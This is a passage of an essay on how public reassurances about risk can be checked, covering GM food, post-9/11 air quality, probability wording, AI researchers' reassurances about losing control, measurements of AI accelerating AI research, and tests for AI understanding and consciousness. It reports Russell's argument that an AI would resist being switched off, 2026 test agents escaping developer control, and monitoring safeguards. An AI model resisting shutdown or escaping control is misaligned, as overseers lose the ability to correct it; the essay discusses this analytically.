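A company that moves a gene into a soya plant has to show that the beans are still safe to eat. Whole foods are hard to test for poisons because an animal can eat only so much soya before the diet itself makes it ill. According to edie, an environmental news service, a joint committee of the United Nations food and health agencies recommended in 1990 that regulators compare the composition of the modified food with that of its natural counterpart and ask for more tests only if they found important differences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation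 and Development (OECD) named this approach "substantial equivalence" in 1993.

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked substantial equivalence in *Nature* on 7 October 1999. They argued that nobody had defined how different two foods could be before they stopped being equivalent, and that scientists could not reliably predict from a food's chemistry whether it would be toxic. IATP, a US institute for farm and trade policy, quotes them as calling it "a pseudo-scientific concept" and a commercial and political judgement "masquerading as if it were a scientific one". They wanted regulators to require biological and toxicological tests instead.

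Several scientists reacted angrily. Miller (1999), a former US drug regulator, replied that the critics had misunderstood substantial equivalence and seemed unaware of the existing standards for new foods. Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada answered in *Nature* that the concept was a starting point for a safety assessment and did not replace one.

Both sides were partly right. Regulators used more specific tests when they knew which hazard to look for. In the mid-1990s, for instance, researchers tested soya beans that a seed company had modified with a Brazil nut gene to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Using blood from people with nut allergies, they found that the beans contained a major allergen, and the company dropped the product. But the defenders' reply did not answer the critics' question, because a starting point also needs a rule for when to stop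 testing, and the word "substantial" did not supply one.

The reassurance has nevertheless held up well. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was less safe than other food. It also found no pattern pointing to harm when it compared trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little of it.

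Comparisons between continents would reveal a large effect of modified food on health but could easily miss a small one. Nobody recorded who ate it, so researchers could not run studies like the Danish ones on vaccines. They have good grounds to say that the foods on sale have caused no large harm, but they can't put a figure like Hviid's 2 per cent on any smaller harm.

### The air in New York

The collapse of the World Trade Center towers on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. Fires burned at the site until December. On 18 September Christine Todd Whitman, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers "that their air is safe to breathe".

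The agency's internal watchdog investigated, and its findings appear in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA’s Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003). EPA officials told the investigators that "safe" had applied only to:

- long-term health effects, leaving out immediate ones;
- the general public, leaving out workers at the site;
- outdoor air;
- healthy adults, leaving out children and the elderly;
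- asbestos, leaving out every other pollutant.

The agency's press releases in 2001 generally mentioned only one of these limits, the one about workers. A mother who took her baby back to a dusty flat would not have known that the reassurance did not cover babies, homes or most of what was in the dust.

The agency also had no results for dioxin or PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) in the air until 28 September, and none for fine particles until 4 October. Its limits for asbestos had little to do with health. It judged outdoor air by a standard for reopening schools after asbestos removal, which regulators had based on the contamination already present on clean filters in 1987. For dust, it used a threshold of 1 per cent asbestos, the smallest amount that one type of microscope could measure. More than a quarter of the dust samples exceeded that threshold.

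According to CBS News' *Ground Zero Air Wasn't That Safe?*, the same watchdog had found in an earlier status report that the agency used a cancer risk 100 times higher than the level it normally considers acceptable. A crisis might justify a looser limit, but people deciding whether to go home needed to know that the limit had changed.

An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality asked for changes to a press release the EPA issued on 16 September, and the EPA made all of them. It cut a sentence expressing concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street, and added a statement from another agency's head that people could safely go back to work in the financial district. The EPA's communications chief told investigators, "I did not feel like it was my press release."

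Marianne Horinko, the EPA's acting head in 2003, replied that Whitman had been answering public fears about asbestos, and that the agency had posted its monitoring data on its website. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no sign that the agency had hidden results. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA’s 9/11 Air Ratings Distorted, Report Says* quoted Horinko as saying that even the early data suggested most people would not have serious problems.

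She may have been right about most people. EPA scientists later concluded, in a draft assessment, that outdoor air was unlikely to harm the general public after the first few days. Independent experts broadly agreed that asbestos outside the site had not raised long-term risks much. People who worked in the rubble fared much worse. In early results from one study of rescue and recovery workers, 78 per cent had suffered lung ailments. Physics Today later reported that workers at the site were twice as likely as the general population to develop serious respiratory problems.

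The reassurance was probably not false for healthy adults worried about asbestos outdoors. For many others, the agency did not have the evidence to say either way, and the investigators thought the question might stay open for years. Later data could not fully replace the measurements missing from the first days, when the dust was thickest.

### Putting odds into words

Words such as "unlikely" and "possible" fall between a bare "safe" and a full calculation. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, learned how loosely people use them. In March 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When an official who had read the estimate asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds.

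Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had meant to convey to the government. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in the textbook chapter *Words of estimative probability*.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75 per cent and "almost certain" about 93, but it did not catch on. In a survey described in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy staff put percentages on 41 expressions. They largely agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". Policy staff consistently gave lower figures than analysts did, so the people who had to act on a warning could think the event less likely than the analysts meant.

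The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, adopted a fixed scale for expressing probability. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10. The panel prints these definitions, so in principle readers can look up what each term means.

Many readers guess anyway. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published an experiment in which American volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the wording was meant to convey. Their estimates were too close to 50 per cent, even when they had the IPCC's definitions. Budescu and other researchers found the same pattern in 24 countries in 2014. Readers' estimates were more accurate when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very unlikely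 (less than 10 per cent)".

Readers who make this mistake will find a warning that harm is "very likely" less alarming than the speaker intended, and a reassurance that harm is "very unlikely" less comforting. Speakers who want to reassure may be tempted to say "safe" instead. Giving the number in the same sentence is a better remedy, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the number, as with British beef in 1990.

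### Learning from what happens next

The Soviet Union did not attack Yugoslavia in 1951, but the office could learn almost nothing from "serious possibility" whether or not an attack came. An analyst who had meant 20 per cent could feel confirmed, while one who had meant 80 per cent could say that the less likely outcome had occurred. If each had written down a figure, the office could have collected several years of estimates and checked whether events given a 20 per cent chance happened about one time in five.

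An agreed criterion does not determine whether a reassurance is true. The claim at L'Aquila about the discharge of energy was easy to check and wrong, while genetically modified food suggests that a reassurance can be true without an agreed criterion. But each Danish study showed parents how much harm the vaccine could still be doing, and a bad result would have shown them that officials were wrong. In New York, when workers fell ill, the EPA could answer that "safe" had never applied to them. When its scientists reached a fairly comforting conclusion about the outdoor air, people who had breathed the dust indoors could answer that the conclusion did not apply to them.

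## What have AI researchers said about the danger of losing control?

On 15 May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that talks on this subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal or smoking a pipe. Turing offered no such comfort because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

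He also raised the possibility of losing control. A machine that could think might think better than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

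Turing was the third of five British computing pioneers to speak in the 1951 BBC series. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found "repeated reassurances" in the talks that the work was not leading to the "electronic brains" described in newspapers. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge professor, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". He cited Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

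Turing replied that Hartree was describing how people used computers in 1951, not how they could use them. Someone can give a machine an order without knowing what will follow, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. A computer does only follow its program, as Hartree said, but the programmer may not foresee the result.

The reassurances on Turing's list could at least be checked. Computers now write good English, for example. Turing also made a checkable prediction, that by the end of the century a computer would probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell whether a machine or a man was answering. No program could do that in 2000, so he was wrong about the date. He was less careful with the word "think". A reviewer in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly, complained of wanting to raise a hand every few minutes to ask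 what Turing meant. Jones points out that Turing did give a rough definition of thinking in passing, as imitating a brain.

### The AAAI panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Most were prominent AI researchers, among them Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The participants discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, and many met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

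One of the panel's three groups dealt with public fears about where AI was heading. The chairs' interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It described an intelligence explosion as computers one day starting to design computers more intelligent than themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a coming technological transformation, which he expected to be wonderful.

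The group suggested telling people outside the field that these radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some panelists also wanted more research to "better define" an intelligence explosion and distinguish different kinds, which they thought would help work out how likely each kind was.

These two recommendations are hard to reconcile. If experts have not settled what an intelligence explosion is, the public cannot know what the experts consider unlikely. The report also gave no probability or date. People can still reasonably doubt a vague idea if every version they have heard sounds implausible.

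Horvitz and Selman gave only one real reason for the scientists' comfort, when they explained why the meeting was held at Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genetic material. Their field was moving fast, and they had recently paused some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI was different because it had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing.

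This was a fair description of AI in 2009, and readers could watch whether progress stayed slow. If scientists were comfortable because progress was slow, they should have become less comfortable when it sped up.

About five years later, some of them did. In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had felt that warnings came from outside AI and were too alarmist. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. After more than 50 years, computers were beginning to see and hear. The field had not predicted this improvement, much of which came from neural networks, an approach many researchers had abandoned.

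Selman still saw no consensus about what to do. He suggested building safeguards, such as separate AI modules that monitor a running system. He deserves credit for saying publicly what had changed his colleagues' minds.

The panel may have been more divided than its interim report suggested. David McAllester, one of its members, said afterwards that many people had supported the wording about outreach, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to make it happen. The slides in Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, replace the panel's "overall skepticism" with "differences on concerns" about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

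### The AI100 report of 2016

The panel gave Horvitz the idea for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project to reassess AI every few years for a century. Seventeen experts led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The report is not an independent second opinion, because five of the 17 had served on the 2009 panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw them.

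The report's summary said the experts had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Later in the report, the experts went further and wrote that no "race of superhuman robots" like those in films was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

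This reassurance is more specific than the one from 2009 because it names a property that a dangerous machine would have. But each part of "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" could mean several things. A goal might be self-sustaining if the machine pursues it without further orders, or only if the machine can also keep itself running. "Long-term" could mean a week or a decade. "Intent" could mean planning towards a result, or could require a mind.

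On the loosest reading, a thermostat qualifies, since it pursues the same temperature for years without new instructions. The experts obviously meant more than that, but they did not say how much more. Elsewhere they wrote that the lack of a precise definition of AI had probably helped the field to grow. That may be true, since researchers can work out what they are studying as they go along, but the lack of a definition is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether to worry.

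In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the report's sentence about superhuman robots. He wrote that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the report "provides no arguments or evidence whatever". He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks. This resembles the boundary-work that Gieryn described.

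Russell was right that the report gave no argument for impossibility, but it did give a reason for its claim about the near future, which was that each AI application took years of specialized research and worked only for its own task. He may also have read the sentence more broadly than intended. A "race of superhuman robots" could mean any machine smarter than people, or only the robot armies in films.

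A bigger problem is that a machine might be dangerous without any goals of its own. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that a sufficiently capable machine would not need the instinct. He argued that it would resist being switched off while pursuing almost any goal people gave it, because it could not reach the goal once it was off.

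Rodney Brooks, one of the 17 experts, argued instead that any program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal would also understand the problems this caused for people. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems and still not treat them as a reason to stop. If Russell is right, the absence of machines with their own long-term goals was a poor proxy for safety, however well anyone defined it.

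Stone and a colleague looked back on the report a little over two years after it appeared. They said the experts had deliberately given little weight to positions they thought too optimistic or too pessimistic, because they wanted a sober assessment from people at the heart of the field. They admitted that a compressed schedule had left the panel less diverse than it should have been. They maintained that general-purpose AI was still science fiction, and they did not say what the experts had meant by "intent".

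### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 researchers were measuring whether AI was speeding up AI research, one part of what the 2009 panel had left undefined. If AI systems design better AI systems, that speedup should occur, and there are several ways to check for it.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested what they call experimental research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and let each attempt use up to 40 hours of one powerful chip. The models and experts only planned experiments and interpreted results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so that a model could not win just by programming well.

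They operationalized taste as efficiency:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

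When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at final scores, they found no acceleration. Scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At that rate, scores improve about 1.8 times in a year, whereas doubling every three months means a sixteenfold improvement. Both figures come from the same experiments, so researchers have to define acceleration as well as taste.

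A second measure is pretraining loss, which is a model's error after the first stage of training, in which it learns only to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published these data for OpenAI's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before.

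METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at choosing experiments (TasteVal) | Doubled every 14 months | Doubles every 3 months |
| Final scores on the same problems | Doubled every 14.6 months | No change |
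| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell by 0.022 a year | Falls by 0.156 a year |
| Anthropic's internal index of model abilities | Used as the baseline | About twice as fast |

None of these figures shows by itself that AI caused the change. The LessWrong user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's loss dropped because two years of human research produced results at once, after the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. But its estimate of that acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

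If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be doing a great deal of the work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If that growth stays the same, researchers have to find better methods about two to three times faster to double the overall pace. They also need computing power for experiments. If that supply does not increase, and labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labour, because the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

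### Did the reassurances fail?

In 2009 the chairs described an intelligence explosion as computers beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. This has arguably begun if helping human researchers counts, but it has not if the computers have to do it without people.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses a stricter definition of an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI has fully automated AI research, until it produces superintelligence. This requires better models to do more research, and that research to produce still better models fast enough for progress to speed up even if nobody adds computing power. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes this more likely but far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

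The panel's doubts about a "large-scale" loss of control raise the same difficulty. AI agents that attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026 had escaped their developers' control, but few people would call that large-scale.

With AI100's phrase, too, people could agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether the report's prediction has failed. On TasteVal, models may pursue the highest score they can get for up to 120 hours without a person directing each step. Someone who thinks five days is long-term could say that the prediction has failed. A defender could answer that the goal does not sustain itself, because people set it and the model stops when its time runs out.

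Even with a written definition, some disagreement would have remained. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up the company's progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

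In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle such questions because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Anthropic and its critics are now arguing about measurements, which the people who disagreed about the 2009 report could not do.

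The companies' own scientists also talk about the subject differently now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI in turn. The 2009 panel wanted to tell the public that something close to this was unlikely.

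### What the panels got right

Both panels were responding to films and popular books. The 2009 report mentions novels and movies about robots running out of control, Kurzweil's writings and a forthcoming film about the singularity. AI100's overview opens by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional. Researchers in 2009 and 2016 were not about to build such robots, and people who had seen those films needed to hear that.

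AI100 also limited most of its claims to the near future. It looked ahead only to 2030 and said the threat was not "imminent", a word that covers at most a few years. In the ten years since, AI has not destroyed humankind. Both panels also acknowledged dangers. The 2009 panel recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, and warned that criminals might one day use malware that learns, although its chairs did not yet know of any such case. AI100 called for more spending on research into the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI.

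This defence works for AI100's main claim, but less well for the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible or for the "low likelihood" that the 2009 panel wanted to publicize, because neither included a date.

A distant danger may also need attention now. Ng, who had served on the 2009 panel, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem. The right time to start depends on how long a solution would take, and neither panel estimated that.

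In an article published shortly after the AI100 report, Oren Etzioni, who served on both panels, reported asking AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of those who responded, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years. He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that experts did not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he had not asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. Etzioni's conclusion is a substituted proxy because it treats a distant expected date as evidence that experts are not worried.

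The AI100 committee wrote that it hoped people would learn from both the successes and the failures of its report's predictions. In 2030, anyone in a typical North American city will be able to check whether self-driving cars have made traffic jams obsolete, as the report said was likely. The report's forecast about machines with long-term goals and intent will be harder to check because readers will first have to decide what it meant.

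## Can it be tested whether AI understands, is conscious or is generally intelligent?

In 2016 the AI100 experts told the public that no machine had "intent". Researchers and companies have also reassured people by denying that AI understands what it writes, is conscious or has general intelligence. Listeners may take these denials to mean that a chatbot can't outwit anyone, can't suffer and won't take every job. Researchers have tried to build tests for all three properties, with uneven success.

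### "It only predicts text"

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. People often cite this as evidence that the model does not understand what it writes. When a Google engineer said in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, a spokesman replied that such systems "imitate the types of exchanges found in millions of sentences".

Vannacci (2026) put the case more carefully in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argued that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for the clever things they do. We do have another explanation for what language models do, the "statistical optimization of token prediction" (a token is a word or part of a word). He said he would change his mind given evidence that the "known generative mechanism alone" cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

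It is hard to see what observation could meet this standard. A computer's output always follows from its arithmetic, and a patient person could trace every step. Neuroscientists may one day do the same for the brain, but people would still be intelligent.

Knowing the goal of training also reveals little about how a network reaches it. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, gives the example of a detective novel that names the murderer at the end. A network might predict the name from how often each character appears, or by following the clues. Developers also go on to reward models for correct answers, working code and the like, so today's models do not simply produce the most likely continuation of a text.

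People who credit machines with understanding have been careless with words for much longer. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and so assume what the program was supposed to show. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it understood anything. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the 1950s whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

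AI companies and researchers still use words for human mental abilities to describe models and name tests. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's description of a class of models that "think before they answer" and the many academic tests with "understanding" or "reasoning" in their names.

### A trick, a map and a proof

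*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes two camps. One holds that language models already understand language, though less well than people do, and the other that they have learned its form without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never felt a tickle. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51 per cent thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

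Mitchell and Krakauer gave an example of why high scores may not settle whether an AI understands. In a standard test, a model was given an argument and had to pick which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's BERT model did almost as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words like "not" helped give away the answer. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

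Larger models can pick up subtler clues that no human would notice. Mitchell and Krakauer therefore thought it possible that any test would contain patterns that let a model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They also admitted that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. If both points are right, no test score could show that a model understands, or prove wrong the people who say it doesn't. Mitchell and Krakauer did list abilities that they thought came with understanding, such as generalizing robustly, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise and explaining oneself to others, and researchers can test those one at a time.

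Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, tested for something similar: a "world model", or a stable picture of how things are that lets a system cope with unfamiliar conditions. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, he and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan, and 99 per cent of the routes it then gave were accurate. But the streets it treated as leading on from a corner often depended on how the traveller had got there, which should make no difference. The map the researchers drew from its answers included nonexistent roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through the grid. MIT's news office reported that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut the model's accuracy to 67 per cent.

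Vafa's test is the best of the three because it identifies a property, provides a way to look for it and shows what goes wrong without it. Its failing model was trained only on directions, so the result shows that a model can give accurate answers even if its map is incoherent. It doesn't show that the large chatbots of 2026 have incoherent maps. Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for a model to understand.

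Mathematics gives evidence in the other direction. BERT relied on clues in the questions that correlated with the right answers. An open problem has no known answer for such clues to match, and a computer check rejects a proof that is merely plausible. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step.

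Earlier in the year, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues played down AI proofs of smaller problems, attributing them mainly to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. That explanation fits the new proof badly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

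Anyone who concluded from "it only predicts text" that models could never do original mathematics was wrong. Vannacci's argument is unaffected, but only because a model produces a brilliant proof by the same mechanism as a bad poem.

### Google and the sentient chatbot

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA for hateful language. He became convinced that it was sentient after it produced text about its rights and its fear of being turned off. In June 2022 he took his story to *The Washington Post*. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)".

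Google published neither the evidence nor the standard it had used. Nobody at Google had said what a sentient chatbot would do differently from one that wrote as though it were sentient. When British officials said there was "no evidence" that people could catch BSE, doctors at least knew roughly what a human case would look like.

Lemoine had no test either. He wrote on Twitter that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question, and that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs. Even people at Google used these terms loosely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president who had examined and dismissed Lemoine's claims, wrote in *The Economist* the same week that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness.

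Google was probably right about LaMDA. In the conversation that Lemoine published, the chatbot said that time with friends and family made it happy. It had no family, so it was evidently producing what a person might say. That is a good reason to ignore what LaMDA said about its feelings, but it does not show that it had none.

Company statements have since differed. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI, which repeats Google's claim and has the same gap. Two months earlier, Joanne Jang of OpenAI had been more careful, separating whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to its users. Surveys can answer the second question, but she thought science could not resolve the first without clear, falsifiable tests. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a *New York Times* interview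 that his company did not know whether its models were conscious, or even what it would mean for a model to be conscious.

Amodei's answer is less reassuring than Suleyman's but describes what is known more accurately. It also allows for precautions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations in case the models' welfare matters.

### Checklists for consciousness

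Some scientists have tried to do better than "no evidence". In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues took several scientific theories of human consciousness and asked what each would require of a machine. They ended up with 14 indicators. These are some of them, simplified:

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | What to look for in an AI system |
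|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | The brain feeds signals back through earlier stages of perception | Feedback loops in the parts that handle input |
| Global workspace | A small shared workspace broadcasts information to many specialized systems | A bottleneck whose contents reach all the other parts |
| Higher-order theories | The brain represents its own mental states | A part that judges which of the system's own perceptions are reliable |
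| Attention schema | The brain keeps a simple model of its own attention | A model that predicts and helps control attention |

The method assesses how a system works, so a chatbot can't pass by describing feelings convincingly. This is important because models learn from human writing about inner life, and developers train them in how to answer questions about their own. Butlin and his colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023, but they also found no obvious technical barrier to building a system that satisfied the indicators.

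It is harder to say what meeting every criterion would prove, because the theories compete with one another and experiments on people have not settled which is right. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested two leading theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, on 256 people. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance, and the results challenged key claims of each.

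The checklist leaves out integrated information theory because Butlin and his colleagues assumed that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Supporters of the theory reject this assumption and think that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran, so they could agree that a system meets all 14 items on the checklist and still deny that it is conscious. Those who accept the assumption would still have to decide how many items are enough and how literally to read them. For example, the parts of a language model all read from and write to a common stream of data. Some could call this stream a workspace, while others could object that it lacks the bottleneck a workspace needs.

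A checklist can still make a denial more specific. Google could have said which indicators LaMDA lacked, and other researchers could then have debated those claims.

A definite test can also mislead people, as Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, pointed out in a letter to readers, *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*. Researchers could define a robot as self-aware if it recognizes itself in a mirror, and such a robot is not very hard to build. Ng recalled that about ten years earlier many news outlets had reported that a robot had passed the mirror test and was "therefore self-aware". Readers didn't know the narrow definition and supplied their own, as with glosslighting. Ng preferred to leave the question of consciousness to philosophers.

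In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues left consciousness out of their definition of general intelligence because they found no scientific consensus on how to determine whether a machine is conscious.

### Many definitions of general intelligence

Ng also wrote in his letter that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "at least decades away". He was using what he thought was most people's understanding of the term, AI that can carry out any intellectual task that a human can. His claim is comforting to anyone worried about losing their job to a machine. It is also easy to defend, because by that definition AGI hasn't arrived as long as there is a single intellectual task that people can do and AI can't.

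Other definitions would give other answers:

| Who proposed it | What counts as AGI or something close to it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Laws or customs may keep a capable system out of work |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, reportedly | Generating $100 billion in profit | A narrow product such as a phone can earn billions too |
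| Suleyman, for "artificial capable intelligence" | Turning $100,000 into $1 million within months | It rewards nothing except profit |
| Marcus in 2022 | Five feats, among them cooking in an arbitrary kitchen | A machine might manage all five and little else |
| Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023 | Handling a wide range of topics and tasks | It sets no standard for how well, so the chatbots of 2023 pass |

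Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed most of these and proposed a scale instead. Its five levels of performance are "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman". The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones, which must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" and said no system had reached "competent AGI".

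The percentiles are less exact than they sound, because they need a list of tasks and there was none. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that Morris and colleagues also did not say how many tasks make a system general or how to measure human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by another DeepMind team, says there was still "no clear framework" for measuring progress. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with people on private tests of each. All the profiles in it are of hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties did not exist.

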